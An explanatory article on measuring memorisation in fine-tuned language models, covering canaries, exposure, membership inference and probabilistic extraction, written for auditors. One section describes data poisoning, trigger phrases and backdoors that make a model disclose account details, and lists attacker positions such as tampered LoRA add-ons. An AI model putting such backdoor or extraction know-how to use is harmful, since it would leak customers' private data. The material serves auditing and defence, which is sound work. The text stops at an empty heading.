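# How language models memorise a few fine-tuning examples, and whether planted examples persist

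## Fine-tuning, memorisation and planted examples

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, chosen for a task or a style of behaviour. A bank might fine-tune a general-purpose model on ten thousand customer messages so that it sorts new ones by topic. The fine-tuned model will usually sort new messages better than the original model. It may also retain details of individual training messages, such as a customer's reference number, even if those messages appeared only a few times. This is called memorisation. It concerns anyone who trains on private data or is unsure where their training data came from, since somebody may have planted a few examples to teach the model something its developer did not intend.

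### How fine-tuning works

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or single digits. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers in the network. Even small current models have hundreds of millions of weights. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and run the model over an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text.

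Supervised fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and uses pairs: an input *x*, made up of instructions and a user's message, and a target response *y*, which is what the developer wants the model to write. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the target in order, *T* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability that the model, with its current weights, assigns to one target token given the input and the target tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign changed. With natural logarithms, a target token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3.

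Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, use this loss in a series of OpenAI experiments on what fine-tuned models retain. Pretraining uses the same formula but sums over every token of the text, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Fine-tuning leaves the input tokens out of the sum, which is known as masking. The technical report *Command A* (2025) describes masking in the training of a commercial model. The model still computes its predictions from the masked input, so the input affects every change to the weights.

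An epoch is one pass through the dataset. The developer divides the data into batches and updates the weights once per batch, and the learning rate scales the size of each update. In their banking experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained for one epoch on 10,003 examples in 313 updates, or about 32 examples per batch, with a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of a similar scale on four customer datasets, with 5,000 examples, one epoch and batches of 8 to 64. In a single epoch, an example that occurs once in the data takes part in one update, along with a few dozen others. A planted example's dose is the number of times it appears during training, which increases with extra copies and epochs.

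Few-shot fine-tuning means updating a model's weights using a handful of examples, or examples that appear only a few times. Few-shot prompting puts examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small add-on. Each frozen weight matrix *W*₀, with *d* rows and *k* columns, gets a companion:

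$$W = W_0 + BA$$

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. Only *A* and *B* change in training. *B* starts at zero, so the model is identical to the pretrained model when training begins. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is less than 1%. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report a trainable share as low as 0.01%.

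Even so small an add-on has room for individual examples. A random four-digit code carries about 13 bits of information, so 64 such codes come to some 850 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 3 million parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). But the add-on may not retain the examples it has room for. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which small trained add-ons led to less memorisation than some other ways of fine-tuning. The learning rate may matter as well, and Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. An auditor should therefore be cautious about applying a result from one method to the other.

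The fine-tuning method also affects how much a model forgets of what it learned earlier, which is relevant to how long a planted example lasts. Biderman and colleagues, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), fine-tuned models on programming instructions and then tested abilities the models had before fine-tuning. The score was 0.414 after full fine-tuning and 0.509 after LoRA at rank 64. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports settings in which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

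### Memorising an example and learning a pattern

In one customer record that Schwarzschild and colleagues made up, the input contains the customer name Lane Keaton, a blanked-out request reference and the message "My top up may have been reverted". The target response repeats the name, gives the topic as a reverted top-up and adds the reference number, 5224.

The model can copy the name from the input and learn to predict the topic from how customers word this complaint, a pattern that other messages in the data share and that also works for new customers. Nothing in the input determines the reference number. The model can learn that a reference has four digits, but if every digit is equally likely, each has probability 0.1 and the four together add 9.2 to the loss. No general rule can reduce this loss for randomly drawn codes. If training raises the probability of each of Lane Keaton's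 digits to 0.9, reducing their share of the loss to 0.4, the weights must hold information specific to this record.

For an audit, the relevant kind of memorisation is the retention of information about a particular training example that the model would not have without training on it. The definition relies on comparing a model trained on the example with one trained without it. Xiong and colleagues list this as counterfactual memorisation, alongside stricter definitions that require the model to reproduce text word for word. Counterfactual memorisation differs from overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of its performance on new data.

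The banking experiment shows both kinds of learning. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' queries sorted by topic. They replaced some of the ordinary examples with 64 different made-up records like Lane Keaton's. On 3,080 held-out queries, accuracy rose from 56.1% before fine-tuning to between 91.3% and 93.9% across 129 saved versions of the model. Once each made-up record had appeared 16 times, the typical true code ranked first among all 10,000 possible codes, even with the code hidden from the input. The measure called exposure is a score for this ranking. Training on ordinary queries alone gave an accuracy of 93.1%, so the test score didn't show that the model had memorised any codes. It couldn't have shown this, because it counts only the topic label and the held-out customers have no reference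 numbers to predict.

It is not always easy to tell whether a model has memorised examples or learned a pattern. In another experiment, the same researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to rewrite emails. This time the input contained the code in binary, and the target gave it in decimal. After 64 appearances per record, both models gave the right decimals for all 64 training codes, but for none of 256 new codes. Format was not the main problem, because when the new codes were supplied in decimal, the smaller model reproduced 224 and the larger 253. The models had mostly memorised which decimal went with each binary code instead of learning to convert between them.

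Some of what the models learned did carry over to new binary codes. Across the versions the researchers examined, the models got the first digit right in 220 to 234 cases out of 256, and the last digit in no more than 45. They may have learned roughly how large a number was without learning the arithmetic, or the new codes may have resembled old ones. The experiment had only one training run per condition and does not show which explanation is right. To distinguish memorisation from generalisation, an auditor has to test inputs that were not in the training data as well as inputs that were.

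### Canaries, fingerprints and poisoned examples

Lane Keaton's record is a canary, a planted example containing a made-up secret, which an auditor inserts to measure memorisation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues described the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). The auditor chooses the secret and how many times to insert it, so she knows what to look for and how often a guess would succeed by luck. She would not know either for certain with a real customer's data. The secret does not have to be a short code. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compares several kinds of canary, including strings of 60 random tokens and passages from the emails of Enron, the failed energy company.

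A model's owner can establish ownership with a fingerprint, which is a fixed and unlikely answer that the model is trained to give to a prompt nobody would type by accident. If a suspiciously similar model turns up elsewhere, the owner can send it the prompt and check for the answer. The owner wants the model to memorise this response and hopes that it will survive any further training by a copier.

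A poisoned example is meant to teach unwanted behaviour. Suppose somebody slips records into the bank's data in which messages with a certain phrase get replies that disclose account details. The attack works if the model responds to new messages with the phrase in the same way, whether or not it can recite the planted records. The phrase is then a trigger, a feature of the input that sets off a trained-in behaviour. The behaviour is a backdoor if it does not appear without the trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, survey triggers that range from single tokens to long templates, topics and a change of language, and recommend treating a trigger as a kind of condition rather than a fixed string.

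The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears. If 180 of 200 messages with the phrase draw out account details, the rate is 90%. This rate needs to be compared with the rate on messages without the phrase. If the model also discloses details in reply to 170 of 200 such messages, it has little or no backdoor, because it discloses them with or without the phrase. Li and colleagues call such a general change safety alignment drift when it moves a model away from its original safety policy, and they point out that one attack can produce both a backdoor and drift.

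These kinds of planted example differ more in purpose than in mechanism. Li and colleagues describe a defence, BackdoorAlign, in which a company that fine-tunes models for customers adds as few as 11 safety examples to a customer's data, each with a secret prefix of 150 random tokens. The company later adds the same prefix to the start of users' prompts to bring out safe replies. Technically, the prefix is a trigger for a trained-in behaviour, planted by the party responsible for safety.

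Who can plant an example depends on access. A canary or a fingerprint normally comes from the developer, or from an auditor whom the developer lets into the training data. For attackers, Li and colleagues distinguish four positions:

- someone who can add examples to the training data but cannot touch the weights, the assumption they find most often in the literature;
- someone who can edit the weights directly;
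- someone who publishes a tampered add-on, such as a LoRA, for others to download and merge into their own models;
- a customer of a fine-tuning service, who can only upload data and observe the output.

Poisoned training data is a practical danger because many organisations collect examples from crowdworkers or open communities and have trouble checking them all. Weight editing and tampered add-ons, however, can leave a backdoor in a model even if its current developer has never handled a poisoned example, so inspecting the developer's own data would not reveal it.

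### The order of work

Someone who has to examine a fine-tuned model faces separate questions about retained text, learned behaviour and survival, and it is easy to let the answer to one stand in for another. Each needs its own test and its own comparison:

1. **Has the model retained the text?** The auditor gives it part of a known training example, such as Lane Keaton's message without the number, and checks how it ranks or completes the rest. The comparison is with examples that were not in the training data, or with a model that never trained on this one.
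2. **Has it learned a behaviour from the examples?** This takes new prompts, with and without the suspected trigger. The behaviours that matter most for security are refusing harmful requests, calling tools, running commands and keeping secrets. A comparison model that trained without the suspect examples shows whether they are the cause.
3. **Does either survive further training?** The auditor trains the model on data free of planted examples, which is known as clean fine-tuning, and repeats the earlier tests. Whatever remains is the persistence of the text or of the behaviour.

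Retention comes first because it is the easiest to test when the auditor has the examples. Scoring the known text requires only the model's probabilities. The result neither establishes nor rules out a backdoor. A model can retain Lane Keaton's number without this affecting how it answers anybody else. A model could also, in principle, disclose account details when given the trigger phrase while being unable to complete any of the records that taught it to do so.

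The behavioural test is harder because, as Li and colleagues stress, defenders typically know neither the trigger nor which examples are poisoned. An auditor who planted the examples knows both, but an outside auditor may have to search for the trigger. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the planted behaviour is absent than a test in which a known trigger has no effect.

Persistence has to be tested last, because a measurement taken after clean fine-tuning has to be compared with one taken before it. Both tests have to be repeated after the clean fine-tuning. If the bank retrains on fresh customer messages and the model no longer outputs Lane Keaton's number, it may still disclose account details when the trigger phrase appears, and only prompting it with the phrase again can show whether it does.

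## Choosing a measure of memorisation

An auditor can test in several ways whether the bank's model has retained Lane Keaton's code, and the results can disagree. For example, training may have made 5224 slightly more probable than other codes, but not probable enough to appear in the model's answers. The measures below are ordered roughly from the most sensitive, which can detect such a small change, to the least sensitive, which gives a positive result only if the model writes out the code. Most need the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as well as the text it generates.

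### Recognition against an unseen foil

A foil is an alternative that could just as well have been the secret but was not in the model's training data. The auditor takes Lane Keaton's record, hides the code in the input, and computes the loss on the true code, 5224. She then computes the loss on another randomly drawn code, say 8061. If the true code has the lower loss, it counts as recognised.

A model that never trained on the record will pass this test half the time, so one success is weak evidence of memorisation. Over 64 records, chance gives 32 successes on average, and 40 or more only about 3% of the time. With enough records, the test can detect a tiny effect of training, because it counts how often the true code has the lower loss, not how much lower it is.

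The loss alone is hard to interpret. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a lower loss than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The foil therefore has to be the same kind of text as the secret. This is easy to arrange for random codes, which can all come from the same generator, but harder for a customer's real complaint, since a paraphrase may be more or less natural than the original. A pretrained model may also assign higher probability to some numbers, such as recent years, and the auditor can check for this by running the same comparison on the model before fine-tuning.

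### Exposure

Exposure uses every possible foil instead of one. The auditor computes the loss for all candidate secrets, sorts them from lowest to highest, and finds the rank of the true one:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true secret})$$

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is 13.29 bits, the maximum. Exposure falls by one bit each time the rank number doubles, so rank 100 gives 6.64 bits and rank 5,000 gives 1 bit.

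Carlini and colleagues introduced exposure together with canaries, and based it on the number of attempts needed to guess a secret. Somebody who guesses four-digit codes at random needs about 5,000 attempts on average. Somebody with access to the model's probabilities can try the codes from most to least probable, and needs as many attempts as the secret code's rank in that order. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second, plus one, so an exposure of 1 means that using the model's probabilities takes as many attempts as guessing at random does on average.

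Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, explains that if a model has learned nothing about a set of canaries, their median exposure is about 1 but their mean is about 1.44. The mean is higher because the logarithm gives extra weight to the few canaries that rank near the top by luck, so a mean of 1.4 across the bank's canaries would be no evidence of memorisation. Even with no learning, a quarter of the canaries will have an exposure of 2 or more.

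For longer secrets the auditor cannot score every candidate, so she scores a random sample and finds the share to which the model assigns at least as much probability as the true secret. If the share is one in a hundred, the exposure is again 6.64 bits. Sampling fails when the secret ranks so high that no sampled candidate is at least as probable. Carlini and colleagues then fit a curve to the sampled losses and extrapolate. Unlike exact exposure, extrapolated exposure has no upper limit, so it can distinguish a secret that barely ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin.

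Scores for different kinds of secret are not directly comparable. A four-digit code with an exposure of 13.29 bits ranks first out of 10,000, but a nine-digit code with the same exposure ranks only about 100,000th out of a billion.

Even if the true code ranks first, the model may not output it. Under greedy decoding, a common setting, the program takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. Suppose the model gives the first digit a probability of 0.3 for 0 and 0.2 for 5, and that after a 5 it gives each of the remaining digits of 5224 a probability of 0.9. The whole code then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.146. If the codes starting with 0 share their 0.3 evenly, each has a probability of 0.0003. The true code ranks first, yet greedy decoding starts with 0 and cannot produce it. Carlini and colleagues saw this happen with a canary that began with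 2 and ranked first out of a billion, while the model's most probable first digit was 0. The ranking also leaves out responses that aren't candidate codes, and the model may be more likely to answer that it has no reference number.

Carlini and colleagues got a similar result when they inserted canaries into the training data of Smart Compose, a large commercial system that completes sentences in Google's email service. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10. This put it in the top thousandth of candidate phrases, but the researchers' extraction methods were still far from recovering it. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore measure ranking and actual output separately in the banking experiment.

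### Membership inference

Exposure needs a list of candidates, and an ordinary customer email doesn't come with one. The auditor can instead use membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, describe the standard test as a game. One player fine-tunes a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over a training example or a held-out one. The other player may query the model, computes a score for the example, and guesses "training" if the score is above a threshold.

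The simplest score is the model's loss on a text, with a low loss taken as a sign that the model trained on it. This works badly because some texts are easier to predict than others. A predictable email that the model never saw can have a lower loss than an unusual one that it trained on.

Researchers judge these tests by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. For example, if the threshold is set so that a test wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 held-out messages, its false-positive rate is 1%. If it also flags 6,630 of 10,000 training messages, its true-positive rate is 66.3%. A test that couldn't distinguish the two groups would flag 1% of both. The false-positive rate has to be low because training examples are often rare among the texts being checked. If an auditor checks 1,000 emails of which only 10 were in the training data, the same test will flag six or seven of the 10 and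 about 10 of the others, so most of the emails it flags will not have been in the training data.

These rates are directly related to exposure. Jagielski shows that a threshold set at the median canary's loss flags half of the canaries and, if the median exposure is 6.64 bits, about 1% of unseen examples. Such a result can also be used to test claims of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can influence a model. Under a guarantee of strength ε, the true-positive rate cannot exceed *e*^ε times the false-positive rate. Rates of 50% and 1% therefore imply that ε is at least 3.9, if each canary appeared once and sampling error is negligible. For repeated canaries, Jagielski divides this figure by the number of copies.

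Membership inference has a poor record on pretraining data. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) cites the MIMIR benchmark, on which a range of earlier methods all performed poorly. Pretraining sets are enormous and the model sees them only a few times, so one text usually leaves little trace. Some apparent successes came from comparing training texts with unseen texts that differed in other ways. If all the unseen texts are newer, for instance, a test can do well by detecting their date.

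Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, often for several epochs. The auditor also often has the pretrained model and can see what fine-tuning changed. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) builds a test on this comparison. For each token, the test subtracts the log-probability under the pretrained model from the log-probability under the fine-tuned model. It keeps only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If three such tokens changed by +0.8, +0.4 and −0.3, the score is 1.2 / 0.3, or 4.

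Memorisation may be detectable even where the model gets the answer wrong, because training on a text has most effect where the model was doing badly. One update pushes up a correct token's score roughly in proportion to one minus its current probability, so a token at 0.95 gets a push of 0.05 and a token at 0.1 gets a push of 0.9. The larger push may raise the right token's probability without making it the top choice.

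The method needs one run of each model per text and no extra training. On encyclopedia text and a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, it found 66.3% of training examples at a false-positive rate of 1%, against 17.5% for the best earlier method. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% the figures were 14.0% and 1.8%. The researchers then compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on news articles. The true-positive rates were:

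| Model | Full, 1% false positives | LoRA, 1% false positives | Full, 0.1% false positives | LoRA, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

For the smallest model with LoRA, the test did hardly better than chance. With Llama-2 it still found more than a sixth of the training examples, so the advantage of LoRA may shrink as models grow. All three models are several years old, and the experiments used only one LoRA configuration (rank 16). Even when the test finds few training examples, the model may have retained more in forms that this score cannot detect.

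In a smaller test on GPT-2-XL with full fine-tuning, Ilić and colleagues detected 54.1% of training examples after only one epoch and 90.2% after three, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The training texts the method missed were longer than average, and its false positives were mostly short texts, averaging 94 tokens against 363 for unseen texts in general. These false positives are a problem for a bank whose customers write short messages, and a reason to use control messages of similar length.

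If the pretrained model is unavailable, the auditor can try Lu and colleagues' method, which puts similar examples, or altered versions of the text itself, in the prompt and measures how much the text's probability rises. The probability of a training text has less room to rise because fine-tuning has already raised it. On a collection of news articles, the method found 51.8% of training examples at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 19.5% for an earlier method that also needs no reference data.

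A high score for a whole text doesn't show that the model memorised the sensitive part. When Tao and Shokri scored tokens separately, they found that in the two texts with the highest overall scores, the model had mainly memorised tokens that were not private. In Lane Keaton's record, the name and the topic could dominate the average and hide whether the model memorised the code. An auditor who knows where the secret is should score its tokens separately.

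### Counterfactual memorisation

The tests so far infer the effect of training from one finished model, sometimes with the pretrained model for comparison. Counterfactual memorisation measures that effect directly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as a difference between two averages:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{mean}\big[M(f, x) : f \text{ trained with } x\big] - \text{mean}\big[M(f, x) : f \text{ trained without } x\big]$$

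Here *x* is the example, *f* is a trained model, and *M* is a score for how well the model predicts *x*. The definition uses averages because two training runs can differ by chance. It is still in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it almost unchanged.

Retraining a model for every example would take far too much compute. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document. Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, and a developer with 128 canaries might need only eight runs, each including a random half of them.

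For *M*, Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. News reports written entirely in capitals and texts laid out as lists had some of the highest memorisation scores, around 0.6. Automatically generated stock reports with many near-copies in the data scored below 0.04, because the models could predict one report from the others. The hardest texts also scored low, since even the models that trained on them had not learned them. A low score can therefore mean that the text was predictable without training on it or that the models failed to learn it. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by the average accuracy of the models trained without the text, which is high if the text is predictable and low if it is hard.

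The measure's sensitivity depends on *M*. If training raises the probability of each of Lane Keaton's digits from 0.1 to 0.3 while another digit remains more probable, the share of correct tokens does not change, but the loss falls from 9.2 to 4.8. The loss is therefore a better measure for canaries.

The difference can miss memorisation when a secret appears in several records. If Lane Keaton's number appears in three records and the developer leaves out only one, the model can still learn the number from the other two, and the difference will be close to zero. To measure what the model has memorised about the customer, the developer has to leave out all three.

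### Probabilistic extraction

None of these measures gives the chance that a user will obtain a secret. Most deployed models choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, often after excluding unlikely ones, rather than using greedy decoding, so they give different answers to the same prompt. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) ask how many attempts a user would need to obtain a secret.

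Let *q* be the probability that the model, given the start of a training example, produces the rest word for word in one attempt. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens under the sampling settings in use. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To reach a chance of at least *p*, a user needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

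If each digit of 5224 has a probability of 0.9, then *q* is 0.656, and three attempts give a better than 95% chance of seeing the code. With a *q* of 0.146, as in the example where greedy decoding started with the wrong digit, passing 95% takes 20 attempts.

One run of the model over the known text gives all the token probabilities, so the auditor can find *q* without generating thousands of answers. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut against 1,000 generated continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes the measure.

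The acceptable number of attempts depends on the secret and on who wants it. Hayes and colleagues suggest comparing *n* with the number of queries an attacker could make, which a company can restrict. Attackers can often check their results elsewhere, for example by trying a card number, so one success among many failures may be enough. A model can also produce a short secret by chance. If it was trained on nothing about Lane Keaton and picks four digits at random, it still has about a 95% chance of producing 5224 at least once in 30,000 attempts. The auditor therefore needs to compare *q* for the true code with *q* for codes that were not in the training data.

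A result applies only to the prompt and settings that the auditor tested. If the program samples only from the 40 most probable tokens and one token of the secret ranks 41st, *q* is zero, though a small change in settings could make it positive. The basic formula also doesn't count near-misses, such as a phone number with different spacing. Hayes and colleagues provide a variant that accepts close matches.

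### Verbatim recall from a prefix

The most common test of recall is also the least sensitive. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a training example, called the prefix, generates a continuation by greedy decoding, and checks whether it matches the original exactly. Unlike most other tests, this one needs only the generated text, and it produces the same result each time.

Greedy decoding can miss a text that the model has retained almost completely. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it would produce the next 50. Greedy decoding got 36 of them right. The correct next token was the model's second choice, and the output then diverged from the original. If the program had picked that token, greedy decoding would have reproduced the rest. With random sampling from the top 40 tokens, the model produced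 the whole continuation 16.2% of the time, so 17 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

The outcome also depends on how much of the text the auditor supplies. Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on financial news with one added sentence containing a social security number. The model completed the number when given its first two to four digits. Xiong and colleagues report that longer prefixes generally make exact reproduction more likely. Researchers have used prefixes of 32 to 500 tokens, so recall rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the prefix lengths match.

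### Completing text without training on it

A long, exact continuation does not prove that the text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced when given the first half, about 150,000 of them for the model with 1.6 billion weights. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

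Near-copies explained many of these completions. A famous quotation with different punctuation, for example, does not count as an exact copy but can teach the model the same words. When the researchers also removed any passage that had five consecutive tokens in common with a target, the share fell to about 1%. The remaining completions were mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no complex passage that a model had produced independently.

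Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose by fine-tuning models of up to 9 billion weights on versions of a recent text, altered so that a search for overlapping word sequences would find no match. In many configurations the models could then complete the original, and larger models generally did so more easily. An auditor who finds no exact match for a string in the training data therefore cannot conclude that the model learned it elsewhere.

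Any test of retained text therefore needs control examples that the model did not train on. Canary controls are easy to make. The auditor creates twice as many canaries as she needs and leaves a random half out of the training data. For real messages, she can use held-out ones from the same source, period and range of lengths. She should also run the tests on the pretrained model, which may already have memorised some of the fine-tuning text. The number of controls limits how precisely she can measure the false-positive rate. With 64 controls, a single false alarm is a rate of 1.6%, so measuring a rate of 1% takes at least several hundred controls, and 0.1% takes several thousand.

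### Which measure to use

The choice of measure depends on what the auditor wants to know and what access she has. An audit with canaries should normally report both exposure and a measure of extraction, as Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend, because a secret can have high exposure without ever appearing in the model's answers.

| Question | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Has training left any trace of a known secret? | Exposure, or recognition if scoring many candidates is impractical | Secrets of the same kind that the model never saw |
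| Was this existing record in the fine-tuning data? | Membership inference, reported as a true-positive rate at 1% false positives or lower | Similar held-out records |
| Did this record cause what the model knows? | Counterfactual memorisation | Models trained without the record and its copies |
| How many attempts would a user need to obtain the secret? | Probabilistic extraction at the deployed settings | The same calculation for unseen secrets |
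| Does the model reproduce the text when only its output is available? | Verbatim recall, with several prefix lengths | Unseen texts and the pretrained model |

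## Designing the planted test examples

Exposure and the other measures describe only the canaries an auditor has planted. The bank wants to know about its real customers, so the canaries need to resemble those customers' records in whatever ways affect memorisation. In experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the same kind of four-digit code could leave no detectable trace or rank first among 10,000. The result depended on whether the customer's message contained the code, how often and when the record appeared, and which other canaries were in the data.

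### Choosing the secret

In *The Secret Sharer*, a canary is a fixed phrase with blanks that the auditor fills at random, such as "My social security number is" followed by nine blanks. Carlini and colleagues advise training with the settings planned for the final model. They found that the wording of the phrase hardly matters, but the kind of random value does. Values unlike anything in the data approximate the worst case, while values that resemble the data give a more typical result.

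Models can still memorise a random secret far less readily than the worst-case example. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) appended a single secret token to ordinary text and used the model's loss to distinguish planted canaries from unplanted ones. They chose secrets that the model was unlikely to produce, such as the rarest tokens in the fine-tuning data. On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, they detected 49.6% of these canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for the earlier design. They think this helps to explain why developers who plant canaries tend to report little memorisation, while other researchers extract training data from large commercial models. The extracted texts are those the models retained best, and a developer's canaries may be much harder to memorise.

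The best canary also depends on how memorisation is measured. Researchers at Google, in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a pretrained model write emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more frequent. They planted 3,000 of these emails and kept another 3,000 as controls. The strangest emails were the easiest to detect by membership inference, but more natural ones worked better when the test was whether the model could reproduce the last 10 tokens from the first 50. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found in *The Canary's Echo* that canaries designed for testing a model are not the best ones for testing its synthetic text. The bank may therefore need different canaries if it plans to release text generated by the model instead of the model itself.

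### The OpenAI experiments

Schwarzschild and colleagues separated the digits of the codes in their 64 bank canaries with commas, as in 5,2,2,4, which makes it easy to score all 10,000 possible codes. Every run had 10,003 examples, whatever the dose. When the researchers compared two conditions, they used the same customers, codes and order of ordinary examples in both.

The researchers repeated the main comparisons on three other tasks. In the first, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights rewrite rough emails, and the planted code goes in the signature. In the second, the same models answer questions about financial tables. In the third, four models that can process images mainly find buttons or fields on screenshots, while the canaries ask them to type a reference code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. Since there are about nine trillion possible codes, the researchers ranked each planted code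 against 19,999 random alternatives, which limits exposure to 14.29 bits.

Fine-tuning clearly improved accuracy on the main tasks, except for the email task, which has no accuracy score. Accuracy on bank queries rose from 56.10% to over 91%. When fine-tuned without canaries, Qwen3-14B went from 21.8% to 70.4% on the financial questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 11.95% to 30.44% on one of the two screenshot benchmarks.

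### Copying and recall

Reference numbers could appear in the bank's real data in two ways. A customer may type the number and the reply repeat it, or the reply may contain a number that an employee looked up elsewhere. Schwarzschild and colleagues built canaries of both kinds. The target response always contained the code, while the input either showed it or had "[redacted]" in its place. After training, they hid the code from the input in both cases and measured exposure. The medians were:

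| Task and model | Code visible in training | Code redacted in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bank queries, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 (the maximum) by 16 |
| Financial questions, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 | 13.29 (the maximum) by 32 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 | 14.29 (the maximum) by 4 |

If a model has learned nothing about 64 codes, their median exposure will be between about 0.7 and 1.4 in 95% of cases. The bank model's median of 1.18 is within this range, so it is no evidence of memorisation, even though the model trained on each code 64 times.

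This is probably because a model that can copy has almost nothing left to learn from such a record. If the input shows 5224, the model already gives each digit a probability close to 1, so training on them barely changes the weights. Pretrained models can often copy without fine-tuning. In the email task, two Qwen3 models copied all 256 test codes before training on any of them. When the number is redacted, the model can only predict it by associating it with the rest of the record.

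A test that leaves the training input unchanged can't distinguish copying from recall, because 5224 is the correct output in both cases. The auditor should run one test with the code hidden and another with the code replaced by a different number, such as 8061, leaving the rest of the input unchanged. In the second test, a model that copies will output 8061, and one that recalls the training record will output 5224. The GPT-OSS-20B models trained on visible codes output the replacement for all 64 canaries, and never produced the original when the code was hidden. On the screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B typed the replacement 91.2% of the time after 128 appearances and never typed the original.

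The researchers also trained models on inputs that contained the code in a disguised form, such as binary. Exposure was then usually between the levels for visible and redacted codes. With four appearances per canary, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's median exposure was at most 1.9 with blocks of characters reversed in the displayed code, 3.05 with each character shifted by four places, and 8.76 with both the shift and a reversal of all eight characters. Exposure also varied a lot between models. After 128 appearances of codes in binary, the median was 2.71 for one image model and 14.29 for another. When the researchers replaced the binary code with a new one, the models often still typed the original code, so they were partly relying on the rest of the screenshot.

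These results suggest that the bank should remove reference numbers from both customers' messages and the target responses when it cleans the data. If it removes them only from the messages, the model must recall the numbers instead of copying them, which could increase memorisation.

### Dose

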